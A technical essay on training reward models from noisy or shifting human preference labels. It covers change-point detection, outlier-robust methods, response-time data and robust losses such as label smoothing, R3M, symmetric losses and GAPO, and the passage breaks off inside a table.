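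Participants learned more from surprising balls in the changepoint version and less from them in the oddball version. In a regression, the coefficient for this difference was 0.71, with a standard error of 0.07. The coefficient for surprise regardless of version was 0.03, not significantly different from zero. Someone who ignored the source of the surprises could easily have concluded that surprise has no effect on learning.

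The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A response called the P300, which began about 300 milliseconds after the ball appeared, was larger after rare events in both versions. A larger P300 predicted more learning in the changepoint version and less in the oddball version. This reversal tended to be strongest in participants whose behavior differed most between the versions (a correlation of 0.54). Nassar and colleagues found no signal that clearly tracked the amount of learning in both versions. They suggest that the brain first registers surprise and only later interprets it according to the context, much as S is the same number under both assumptions. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not manipulate the P300 directly.

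The experiment is good evidence that people can use an assumption about the source of surprises, but it doesn't show that they can work out which assumption is correct, because participants read how the balls would behave and practiced with the cannon visible before each version. Someone training a reward model gets no such instructions and has to choose the assumption or infer it from the ratings.

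### From numerical ratings to preference labels

The basic reversal also applies to preference labels. S requires only the probability of an observation under two beliefs, so the observation does not have to be a number. Liakoni and colleagues also tested their change-point algorithms on sequences of five categories, and Modirshanechi and colleagues show that one change-point model covers numerical predictions, sequences of two symbols and repeated choices between two options.

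Christiano and colleagues allowed for outliers in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under this assumption, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 3 has a 54% chance of being a random answer, rising to 89% at a gap of 5. In training, the gradient from the contradicting label is 0.44 at a gap of 3 and 0.11 at a gap of 5, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 under the plain Bradley-Terry model. Once the gap passes about 1.5, a more surprising label therefore has less influence on their reward model, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry it would have more.

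The change assumption is harder to transfer, partly because a label for B shows only that B won once, whereas a rating of 100 gives the learner a new value to move to. When the initial prior is even, S is large only if the learner was almost certain of the opposite label. A learner that allows for 10% random answers gives every label at least a 5% chance, so S never exceeds 10. With p = 0.01, no single label can raise the probability of a change above about 9%, so the learner needs several surprising labels before it can conclude much.

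Rating noise also means something different for labels. In the Kalman filter, s can be large or small whatever the true value is. Piray and Daw point out that this is impossible with two outcomes, because their average determines their variance. If B wins 25% of comparisons, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, whether the raters are careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones. The learner has to replace s with a separate assumption about how often labels are flipped, which cannot be tested with labels on one pair.

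Another difficulty is deciding what to restart. In the cannon game, the only thing to learn is the cannon's direction. A reward model uses the same parameters to score every output, and a change in preference usually affects only some of what it has learned. Users of a coding assistant who no longer want long explanations still want code that runs. Returning the whole reward model to its initial prior would discard what it had learned about working code along with the outdated preference for long explanations. The change-point model of Liakoni and colleagues also assumes that the new value is unrelated to the old one, and they note that it does not allow for a return to an earlier state. Users might, for example, want long explanations again when they start learning a new programming language.

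The formulas also require a measure of how confident the learner is in its prediction. The learner with 18 labels and the learner with 998 both predicted B with a probability of 5%, but the same label should move them by different amounts. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) makes a related point with an example in which two colleagues each give a candidate a 25% chance of becoming chief executive. One strongly expects somebody else to win and the other has no opinion, so only the first has a firm belief that the candidate's appointment would contradict. A standard reward model outputs only a score, so a developer using these formulas would have to add a measure of confidence, such as the disagreement among several reward models.

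Finally, the developer has to choose p. Liakoni and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong value. With little noise in the observations, errors rose sharply for every algorithm when changes came more often than the assumed rate of 0.4%. With heavy noise, the same mistake increased errors much less for several algorithms, including the exact one. Preference labels are noisy, so a wrong p may be fairly harmless for them too, although these simulations involved much simpler quantities than a reward model's scores. Every algorithm in the tests also correctly assumed that the rare events were changes, and only their frequency varied. Confusing changes with careless ratings can do far more harm. In the table above, a learner that mistakes a careless rating of 90 for a change moves its estimate 33 points in the wrong direction.

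## Can a learner tell rating noise from a real change in preferences?

A rating mistake and a change in preferences may explain a single surprising rating equally well, but a learner can often tell them apart by waiting for more ratings. The next rating tends to return to the old level after a mistake and to stay near the new level after a change. Waiting also means that the learner responds late to real changes.

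### What the order of ratings reveals

Volatility and rating noise both make ratings more variable, but volatility raises the correlation between one rating and the next, while rating noise lowers it. Piray and Daw base their theory on this difference.

Under the assumptions of the Kalman filter, a learner can estimate both volatility and rating noise from the jumps between successive ratings. Each jump equals the drift in the true value, plus the noise in the new rating, minus the noise in the old one. Its variance is v + 2s, where v is the volatility (the variance of the drift) and s is the variance of the rating noise. Each rating's noise affects two successive jumps in opposite directions, so the covariance between them is −s. The learner can therefore get s from the covariance, then subtract 2s from the variance to get v.

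For example, the jumps between successive ratings have a variance of 6 both when v = 4 and s = 1 and when v = 0 and s = 3. But the next rating reverses, on average, only a sixth of each jump in the first case, compared with half in the second. The best long-run learning rate is 0.83 in the first case and zero in the second.

The order of preference labels also helps distinguish noise from changing preferences. Suppose half of all labels favor answer A and half favor answer B. If raters are always indifferent, successive labels agree 50% of the time. If raters instead alternate between long spells in which 90% of labels favor A and equally long spells in which 90% favor B, successive labels agree about 82% of the time. A developer who discards the dates of the labels loses this evidence.

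In Piray and Daw's model, v and s are unknown and can themselves change, which makes an exact calculation impractical. Their learner keeps a set of guesses, each a pair of values for v and s, and runs a separate Kalman filter for each. It gives more weight to guesses whose filters predict the next observation well. About 100 guesses gave a good approximation. In 10,000 simulations with low or high volatility and low or high noise, the learner's estimates followed the true values, and its learning rate adjusted accordingly. The simulated values drifted much as the learner assumed, so the simulations show that the two quantities can be separated in principle but leave open whether the method would work on messier human ratings.

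### Mistaking noise for change

In this model, volatility and noise are alternative explanations for the same surprises, so the more variation a learner attributes to one, the less remains for the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. A learner that underestimates noise will therefore overestimate volatility, and vice versa.

Suppose that preferences are fixed and s is 3, but the learner holds its estimate of s at 0.5. The jumps between ratings have a variance of 6, and the learner attributes only 1 of it to noise. If it attributes the other 5 to volatility, its learning rate settles at about 0.92, and it follows nearly every random error. Conversely, a learner that assumes preferences never change treats a real shift as evidence that ratings are noisy, so it learns more slowly when it should learn faster.

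Piray and Daw simulated both mistakes by fixing the learner's estimate of either noise or volatility at a small constant. With noise fixed, the learner wrongly raised its learning rate in noisier conditions, and with volatility fixed, it wrongly lowered its rate in more volatile ones. They also tried a common shortcut that estimates the two quantities as if they were independent, but found it hard to reproduce explaining away with it. A developer who adds separate estimates of noise and change to a reward model could run into the same problem.

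The theory may also resolve an old disagreement about animal learning. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then left out the shock a few times. These rats learned faster than others when the shock later became stronger. But animals rewarded after only half of the cues take longer to stop responding once the rewards end, even though they received fewer. In Piray and Daw's model, a break in a reliable sequence suggests change, while irregularity from the start suggests noise. They acknowledge that individual results may have other explanations.

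People sometimes appear to confuse noise with real change. In *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan (2026) asked 50 participants to choose repeatedly among three options. The best option paid off 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, and a different option became the best every 25 or every 10 rounds. When changes were rare but payoffs were noisy, more anxious participants learned faster from rewards, although a good learner would slow down. In the noisiest of these conditions, they also earned less than less anxious participants. Learning rates did not differ with anxiety when changes were frequent. The pattern matches a learner that underestimates noise, but the learning rates come from a fitted model and their link with anxiety is a correlation.

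### How long a careful learner must wait

Suppose raters have preferred A to B 90% of the time, and a complete reversal would lower that to 10%. The learner starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a reversal has happened. A label for B is nine times as likely after a reversal as before it (0.9 / 0.1), so each one multiplies the odds by nine. The last column shows the same calculation for a smaller change, in which support for A falls from 60% to 40% and each label for B multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

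| Labels for B in a row | Odds of a change from 90% to 10% | Probability | Odds of a change from 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 7.5% | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 42% | 0.0034 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 87% | 0.0051 |

The learner should barely react to one contrary label, but after four in a row a complete reversal is much the better explanation.

This example is easier than the real problem because it specifies exactly what a reversal would look like, considers only reversals that happened before the first of these labels, and treats the labels as independent. If one tired rater supplied all four, they might provide little more evidence than a single label.

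Even so, the learner needs an average of five labels after the change before a reversal becomes more likely than not. Some labels still favor A after a reversal, and each of these divides the odds by nine. For the change from 60% to 40%, the learner needs 18 more labels for B than for A, which takes 90 labels on average. A learner that acted sooner would react to more false alarms. A reward model's labels are also spread over many pairs of outputs, so detecting a change means combining evidence from different pairs. This requires assumptions about which preferences would change together.

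### Detecting changes among outliers

Many standard methods for finding change points assume that noise follows a bell curve, so they mistake outliers for changes. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) gives the example of a probe that measures rock as it descends a borehole. Its readings shift abruptly when it enters a new layer, but it also malfunctions for short periods and records very low values. Most analyses of these data have used a version with the malfunctions removed.

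Their method divides a sequence into segments, each with its own level. It chooses the division that minimizes the sum of the losses on the individual observations plus a fixed penalty for every change point. Suppose that ratings cluster around 20 with a standard deviation of 10, that the loss is the squared error in standard deviations, and that the penalty is 30. A single rating of 100 is eight standard deviations away, so it adds 64 to the total. Putting that rating in its own segment requires two change points, which add only 60, so the method reports two changes where there was one outlier.

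Losses that grow more slowly, such as the absolute error, still lead to this mistake, but only when a rating is more extreme. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that with any loss that grows without limit, a sufficiently extreme observation will get its own segment. A bounded loss prevents this. If each rating can add at most 9 to the loss, a segment needs at least four ratings before giving it its own level can reduce the total loss by more than the penalty of 30. In general, every detected segment must be longer than the penalty divided by the maximum loss per rating.

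The usual loss for a preference label has no upper limit, unlike a rating on a fixed scale. If the reward gap is 20, a contrary label has a loss of 20. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which would cap the loss at about 3. With a penalty of 10 per change point, the method would then need at least four labels to report a change.

The protection fails when outliers cluster at similar values for longer than this minimum, and the method reports a change. The method also ignores real changes shorter than the minimum. The difference between an outlier and a brief change therefore depends partly on how long the developer thinks a change should last.

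*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) modifies a method that considers every possible time since the last change. After each observation, the method updates the probability of each possible time and the estimate of the current level given that time. In the standard version, an outlier fits badly with every long stretch of stable data, so the method may treat it as the start of a new stretch. The robust version limits how far an extreme observation can move the estimates. On stock market data from a day in April 2013 with a brief crash, the standard version detected three change points and the robust version detected none. The robust version requires continuous data, so it could suit numerical scores but would not work directly on preference labels.

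Any detector takes some time to detect a change. In *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study numerical data in which up to a fraction ε of the observations can come from any source, including an adversary. They derive lower limits on the delay for any detector that keeps its probability of a false alarm below α.

- If the change is too small relative to ε, no detector can find it reliably, however long it waits.
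- For moderate changes, the delay is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the size of the change, so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.
- For very large changes, the delay stops shrinking and is at least roughly proportional to log(1/α) / log((1 − ε)/ε).

When ε is 10%, the denominator in the last formula is log 9, which corresponds to the factor of nine in the example above. An adversary can make 10% of the observations from before the change look as if they came after it, and 10% of those from after it look as if they came before. A single observation therefore can't multiply the odds by more than nine, however large the real change is.

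Contamination can also hide a small change in preference labels. Suppose that honest raters supply 90% of the labels and their support for A falls from 55% to 45%. If the other 10% of labels favor A 5% of the time before the change and 95% of the time afterwards, the overall share of labels favoring A stays at exactly 50%, even though the honest majority has switched sides.

Tang and colleagues also give a detector that compares robust averages of early and recent observations and nearly reaches their limits. But it needs ε as an input, and its guarantees hold only when ε is below 9%. A developer who can't tell dishonest ratings from honest ones would struggle to supply ε.

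### What preference labels hide

The order of the labels can show that something has changed without showing what changed. Suppose that 80% of labels favor A over B. If raters never flip a label by mistake, the reward gap is 1.39. If they flip 10% of labels, they actually prefer A 87.5% of the time, and the gap is 1.95. If they flip 20%, they prefer A every time, and the gap is infinite. More labels on the same pair can't distinguish these possibilities, because all of them predict 80%.

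If support for A then falls from 80% to 70%, the gap may have shrunk from 1.39 to 0.85, or the preference may be unchanged and the flip rate may have risen from 0 to 17%. A learner can be more confident that the preference has changed if the majority switches to B, because random flips at a rate below 50% can't cause that.

Labels on a third output, C, can help if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Reward gaps add up, so A should beat C 94% of the time with no flips, but only 88% of the time with a 10% flip rate. This test assumes the flip rate is the same for every pair, so it fails if, for instance, raters make fewer mistakes on the easier comparison between A and C.

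Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, consider noise that varies from one answer to another. They work with ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If raters mark a good answer as bad with probability μ and a bad answer as good with probability ν, then

observed share of thumbs-up = (1 − μ − ν) × true share + ν.

This is one equation with three unknowns. An observed share of 60% could come from a true share of 60% with no errors, a true share of 80% with μ = 25%, or a true share of 50% with ν = 20%. Noisy ratings alone generally can't identify error rates that differ between answers, so Pan and colleagues add a small set of trusted ratings.

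### How response times can help

The time a rater takes to choose may provide some of the missing information. Psychologists often describe choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. When the preference is stronger, the evidence reaches the threshold sooner on average. The model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, so a learner can use the extra information in response times without changing how it models the choices.

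Suppose again that about 80% of labels favor A. Every rater might have the same mild preference, with a reward gap of 1.39, or four-fifths of the raters might strongly prefer A and one-fifth strongly prefer B, with gaps of 5 and −5. The labels look the same in both cases, but the average gap in the second is 3. In the drift-diffusion model, raters who share the mild preference take about 2.2 times as long to answer as raters in the divided group.

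Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this relationship to estimate the average preference of an anonymous group with mixed tastes, which can't be identified from choices alone. They weight each choice according to its response time and average the results. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average as data accumulate, even if each rater supplies only one label. Their method assumes everyone follows the drift-diffusion model and has the same threshold, which it estimates mostly from the fastest responses. The method matched a version that was given the threshold in tests on simulated data and on data from an existing experiment about choices between payments at different times.

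Response times could also help explain a fall in agreement from 80% to 70%. If preferences have weakened, the model predicts that raters will take about 9% longer. If raters are hitting the wrong button more often after making up their minds, their response times should stay the same. But 9% is a small difference when raters may spend minutes reading two long answers. A careless rater who clicks immediately would also look like someone with a strong preference.

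In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to help predict the choices of a new group of raters. Their model receives a few examples of the group's choices and predicts the next one without retraining. On simulated data, a small language model trained only on choices was 92.5% accurate for familiar kinds of raters and 69.4% accurate for new ones. With response times, its accuracy was 90.5% and 87.5%. On data from 42 people choosing between foods, response times raised accuracy for new groups from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 examples.

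The paper proves only that a simplified model with a fixed linear decoding rule can't recover every new set of preferences from choices alone, although it calls adapting to unseen preferences this way "fundamentally impossible". A learner that fits a new Bradley-Terry model to enough labels from one consistent rater doesn't have this limitation. The theory behind the response-time method assumes that several raters share the same preferences and answer the same questions, so that it can average their choices and response times.

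Developers would need to start collecting response-time data. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) report in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include time stamps, although experiments often have usable ones even when they were not designed to study response times.

### When different causes produce the same labels

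Some causes are indistinguishable however many labels the learner collects. Suppose that support for long explanations falls from 60% to 40% and stays there. There are at least three ways this could happen:

- Every rater has become less likely to prefer long explanations.
- Nobody has changed, but the mix of raters has. If experienced programmers prefer long explanations 20% of the time and beginners 80% of the time, support falls from 60% to 40% when the share of beginners drops from two-thirds to one-third.
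- A coordinated group has taken over a third of the labels and always votes for short explanations, while everyone else still prefers long ones 60% of the time.

The pooled labels have the same probability in each case, so they can't change the learner's prior odds. Outlier-tolerant detectors don't help, because they classify only brief deviations as outliers. They would correctly report a change point, but the change might be in who is rating or in how honest the raters are.

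### Information that can separate the causes

**Rater identities** let a learner check whether the same people are labeling differently. Returning raters should label much as before if only the mix of raters has changed, but many should label differently if preferences have changed generally. A coordinated campaign may appear as a sudden shift in a few accounts or an influx of new ones, though a group of honest raters who have changed their minds can look similar. Identities are less useful when most people supply only a few labels. A single reliability score for each rater can also mislead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompts and much less so on others.

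**Repeated questions** keep the outputs the same, so a shift in answers can't come from a change in what the system produces. The interval between repeats matters. Suppose raters who see a pair twice in one week give different answers 18% of the time, which is what a flip rate of 10% would produce. If they give different answers 30% of the time when the repeats are three months apart, that flip rate alone can't explain the increase. A rater whose preference has reversed will give different answers 82% of the time, so about 19% of preferences must have reversed to raise the total from 18% to 30%.

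This calculation assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers and that the flip rate hasn't risen. The developer can check the flip rate by including some short-interval repeats in the later round. The calculation also assumes that the answers are not the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, which can differ without any change in preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch raters whose labels drift.

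Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a returning rater's answers might also shift with working conditions. Tracking rater identities and repeating questions would not reveal this unless someone also recorded the conditions.

**Trusted raters** provide a standard that doesn't depend on the rest of the data. Pan and colleagues' CleanRM method trains a network to estimate the error rates μ and ν for each answer. It uses these rates to reconstruct the error-free ratings, and adjusts the rates until the reconstructed ratings resemble the trusted ratings of similar answers. The reward model then trains on a loss that corrects for the estimated errors. If the estimated rates are right, this loss equals, on average, the loss on clean ratings. Pan and colleagues suggest getting the trusted ratings from expert audits or from several people rating the same answer.

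The method relies on the trusted ratings representing the true preference. This can be a problem, as in an example from Pan and colleagues with two reasonable answers, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so a rater who sincerely values empathy more counts as a source of noise. Old trusted ratings would cause a similar error after preferences change, because the correction would treat the new preference as a mistake. To detect a change, the developer needs to ask trusted raters again. If their answers shift along with everyone else's, a real change becomes more likely. If they don't, the cause may be bad ratings, or the trusted raters may not share the users' tastes.

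**Asking raters why** they chose an answer can uncover a consideration that the labels don't show. If a user explains that they now know the tool and only need the code, the learner has reason to expect the change to last and a hint about which other preferences it affects. But an explanation doesn't prove that the rating was deliberate. In Wu's experiment, people readily justified choices they had not made, and someone who falsifies a rating can falsify the reason too. Explanations are therefore better for suggesting what may have changed than for confirming that it did. A developer can test the suggestion by asking other raters to compare answers that differ only in that respect.

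## How can training limit the influence of wrong labels?

Suppose that raters' preferences are fixed and every wrong label is an accident. Ordinary training gives these wrong labels too much influence. If the reward model scores one response 3 points above another, a label that prefers the lower-scored response has a gradient of 0.95, about twenty times that of a label that agrees with the model. Developers can change the loss so that labels that contradict the model count for less, leave out labels that look wrong, or estimate how often raters err and correct for it.

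Random errors reduce accuracy moderately. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), accuracy on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the training labels were random, which amounts to flipping a quarter of them. A perfect method could therefore have recovered at most 8.6 percentage points. However, Wu's experiments showed that accuracy understates the damage to the size of the reward gaps.

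Many tests of these methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by the log ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference copy saved before this training. DPO applies the same loss to the difference between two answers' scores as reward model training does, so a robust loss designed for one also works for the other.

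### Changing the loss

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability f of being wrong. If L(d) is the ordinary loss, −log σ(d), the smoothed loss is

(1 − f)L(d) + fL(−d),

and its gradient is 1 − σ(d) − f. With f = 0.1, a label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a gradient of 0.85 instead of 0.95. A label that agrees with the gap has a gradient of −0.05, so it narrows the gap it supports. Even unanimous labels can't push the gap past 2.2, where the model gives them a probability of 90%.

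Label smoothing prevents overconfidence, but it also shrinks the learned reward gap between responses, which random label flips already make too small. If the true gap is 3 and raters flip 10% of labels, ordinary training produces a gap of 1.8, and training with smoothing produces a gap of 1.3.

A different formula removes the shrinkage:

[(1 − f)L(d) − fL(−d)] / (1 − 2f).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels, so it is called the unbiased correction. It corrects the average effect of the labels, not each wrong label. Compared with ordinary training, it adds f/(1 − 2f) to the size of every label's gradient, including those of wrong labels. With f = 0.1, the addition is 0.125, and a label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a gradient of 1.08. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, these additions widen the gap on balance, by just enough to restore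 it from 1.8 to 3.

The correction needs the flip rate, and it relies on correct labels to cancel the extra push from wrong ones. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so correct labels on some pairs have to cancel wrong labels on others. At a flip rate of 40%, the extra push is 2, twice the largest gradient possible in ordinary training. A flexible model may fit each wrong label harder instead.

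R3M uses a cap instead. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label its own offset, δ, which represents whatever made the rater depart from the true preference. Training adds the offset to the reward gap and charges a penalty of λ for each unit of it:

−log σ(d + δ) + λδ.

Increasing δ reduces the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(d + δ), the prediction error, and increases the second at a rate of λ. The offset therefore grows until the error falls to λ, or stays at zero if the error was already below λ. The gradient on the reward gap is then the smaller of 1 − σ(d) and λ, so the penalty has the same effect as capping the gradient at λ. With λ = 0.75, a label that contradicts a gap of 3 gets an offset of 1.9 and a gradient of 0.75.

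The cap limits the influence of extreme labels without removing it, since a label that contradicts a gap of 30 also has a gradient of 0.75. A low cap affects ordinary labels as well as outliers. At λ = 0.1, which Bukharin and colleagues chose for several of their robot experiments, even a label that agrees with the model gets an offset unless the gap exceeds 2.2, and all labels below that point have the same gradient.

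Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the true rewards about as accurately as training on clean data if the number of wrong labels is small compared with the number of rewards to estimate. With a constant flip rate of 10%, a large enough dataset has too many wrong labels to meet this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n labels, which is equivalent to λ = 1 for each label. The prediction error is always below 1, so at this setting every offset is zero and R3M is identical to ordinary training. The theorem therefore shows how well ordinary training tolerates a few wrong labels, and the evidence for the offsets comes from the experiments, which used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9.

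Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, look for losses that random flips can't distort at all. A loss is symmetric if L(d) + L(−d) always equals the same constant, K. With a flip rate of f, the average loss is then

(1 − f)L(d) + fL(−d) = (1 − 2f)L(d) + fK.

When the loss is symmetric, flipped labels scale it down and add a constant, which doesn't move its minimum. This holds for any flip rate f below 50%, so the developer doesn't need to know f. The ordinary loss is not symmetric, but three simple alternatives are: the sigmoid loss, σ(−d); the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as d goes from −1 to 1 and is flat elsewhere; and the unhinged loss, 1 − d.

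| Loss | Label contradicts a gap of 3 | Label contradicts a gap of 6 | Label agrees with a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing, f = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Unbiased correction, f = 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| R3M, λ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Christiano and colleagues' 10% random answers | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
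| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the step size multiplies every number in a row by the same factor, so the comparison within each row matters most. In ordinary training, one label has twenty times as much influence as the other. The unbiased correction reduces that ratio to about six, and the sigmoid and unhinged losses give both labels the same influence.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, the ordinary loss stops widening the gap at 1.1. The sigmoid loss keeps widening it, though half as hard as it would if raters were unanimous, so the final gap depends on when training stops.

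The paper also claims that symmetric losses handle errors that favour one side. It proves that such errors have the same effect as random flips at the average error rate, because swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the label. This works for raters who favour whichever answer comes first, if the order is random, but not for the paper's own example of a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality, if the reward model can recognise GPT-4's style. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answer 40% of the time, but raters flip 40% of the labels that should go against it. GPT-4's answer then gets 64% of the labels (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), and every loss in the table will train the model to rank it higher, except ramp, which may not change the model at all.

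### Experiments with artificial errors

Nishimori and colleagues first trained small image models to compare pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% for the ordinary loss, 85.6% for sigmoid and 86.8% for ramp. With 40% flipped, it was 58.3%, 68.8% and 70.8%, respectively. The unhinged loss has the same theoretical guarantee as sigmoid and ramp, but reached only 77.7% with no labels flipped. The models trained for a hundred passes over 10,000 pairs, easily long enough for those using the ordinary loss to memorise wrong labels.

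The effects were smaller for language models. The researchers trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained model's answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
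| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| DPO with unbiased correction | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The unbiased correction did no better than plain DPO even when given the true flip rate, so its guarantee about averages was of little use in a single pass over 20,000 pairs. The sigmoid loss helped, but more than half of its lead on UltraFeedback appeared with no labels flipped. The loss may have limited the effect of errors already in the data, or it may prevent overfitting for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

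Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on unaltered data by training Llama-2 7B using DPO, with and without the method's offsets. They used Claude 3 to compare each version's outputs with those of the model before preference training. Adding the offsets raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF dialogues and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. The tests used 800 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points.

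R3M gave offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that the datasets contain noisy preferences, and Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that had offsets. But a label gets an offset whenever the model gives it a probability below 1 − λ, which was 15%, 25% or 35% at the settings they tried. Like Cleanlab's flags, offsets mark labels to which the model gives a low probability, so the 1.2% and 10.8% are not error rates.

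For simulated robots, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from known rewards and introduced three kinds of error. One made choices more random, another gave more weight to the end of each clip, and a third reversed the clearest comparisons. They measured the robot's reward as a share of what it earned when trained on the true rewards.

R3M beat ordinary training in almost every test. When choices were more random, for example, its share rose from 0.67 to 0.85 for a four-legged robot and from 0.41 to 0.65 for a hopping one, although results varied widely between runs. These choices came from the Bradley-Terry formula with all rewards divided by 2, and none was an outlier in R3M's sense. The method may therefore have helped, again, for a reason other than the one its design assumes.

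Both methods did poorly when many clear comparisons were reversed. With 6% of labels reversed, the four-legged robot earned 0.88 of the full reward under ordinary training and 0.92 under R3M. With 25% reversed, it earned 0.21 and 0.26. The robot result may not carry over to other tasks, because Wu found that reversing clear comparisons harmed a chatbot's reward model less than reversing close ones.

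### When errors follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a method called GAPO for weighting pairs. GAPO sets each pair's weight by testing whether its score gap would survive a small change to the model, rather than by how badly the model predicts the label.

For each batch, GAPO finds the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most reduce the average gap between chosen and rejected answers. It temporarily moves the parameters that way, measures how far the gap of each pair falls, and restores them. If a gap falls by Γ, the pair gets the weight

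βσ(γ − βΓ),

where β and γ are constants that the developer chooses. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a pair whose gap falls by 0.5 gets 39% less weight than a pair whose gap doesn't move. The idea is that a gap which collapses under a slight disturbance may rest on a wrong label or an accident of the training data.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF and flipped labels in two ways. In one set of tests they flipped labels at random. In the other they chose which labels to flip by the length of the answers, so that the errors taught the model to prefer shorter ones. They compared GAPO with DPO and with Dr. DPO, a version designed for noisy labels. With random flips the three methods stayed close together, and at a flip rate of 40% their accuracies were 59.8%, 57.0% and 58.8%. Flips that depended on length produced very different results:

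| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, which was designed for noisy labels, did worse than both plain DPO and guessing. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that the model predicts badly. This helps when wrong labels are scattered, because the model can't predict them. But "shorter is better" is an easy rule to learn, and a model that has learned it predicts the correct labels badly. Dr. DPO then probably gave less weight to the labels that could have corrected the mistake. GAPO declined more gradually, but at a flip rate of 40% it was no better than DPO.

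GAPO's weights are only loosely related to label errors. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. About 70% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were therefore correct.

In a test on a larger model, Mistral-7B, GAPO's advantage shrank with noise rather than growing. The comparison was with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, on AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares answers. Without added errors, GAPO scored 35.7 and SimPO 32.1. With 20% of labels flipped, they scored 27.8 and 25.1, so GAPO's lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.7. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step.

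### Leaving out suspicious labels

Some methods filter out suspicious labels instead of changing the loss to reduce their influence. *RIME* (2024), an early example for training simulated robots, filters labels by how confidently the reward model predicts them. This filter is useless at the start of training, when the predictions are close to random, so RIME gives the reward model a warm start by training it before any human labels arrive.

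A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. Co-Teaching, developed for image classification, trains two networks, each selecting examples for the other to learn from. Similarly, collaborative reward modelling (2025) has two reward models review each other's labels. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but not when both have learned the same misleading rule, such as a preference for short answers.

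In their work on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which also compares each rating with those of similar answers. It works with ratings of single answers, such as good (1) or bad (0). For example, a batch might contain five answers, where A, B and C are similar to one another, and D and E are similar to each other but unlike the first three.

| Answer | Rating | Model's prediction | Squared error |
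|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
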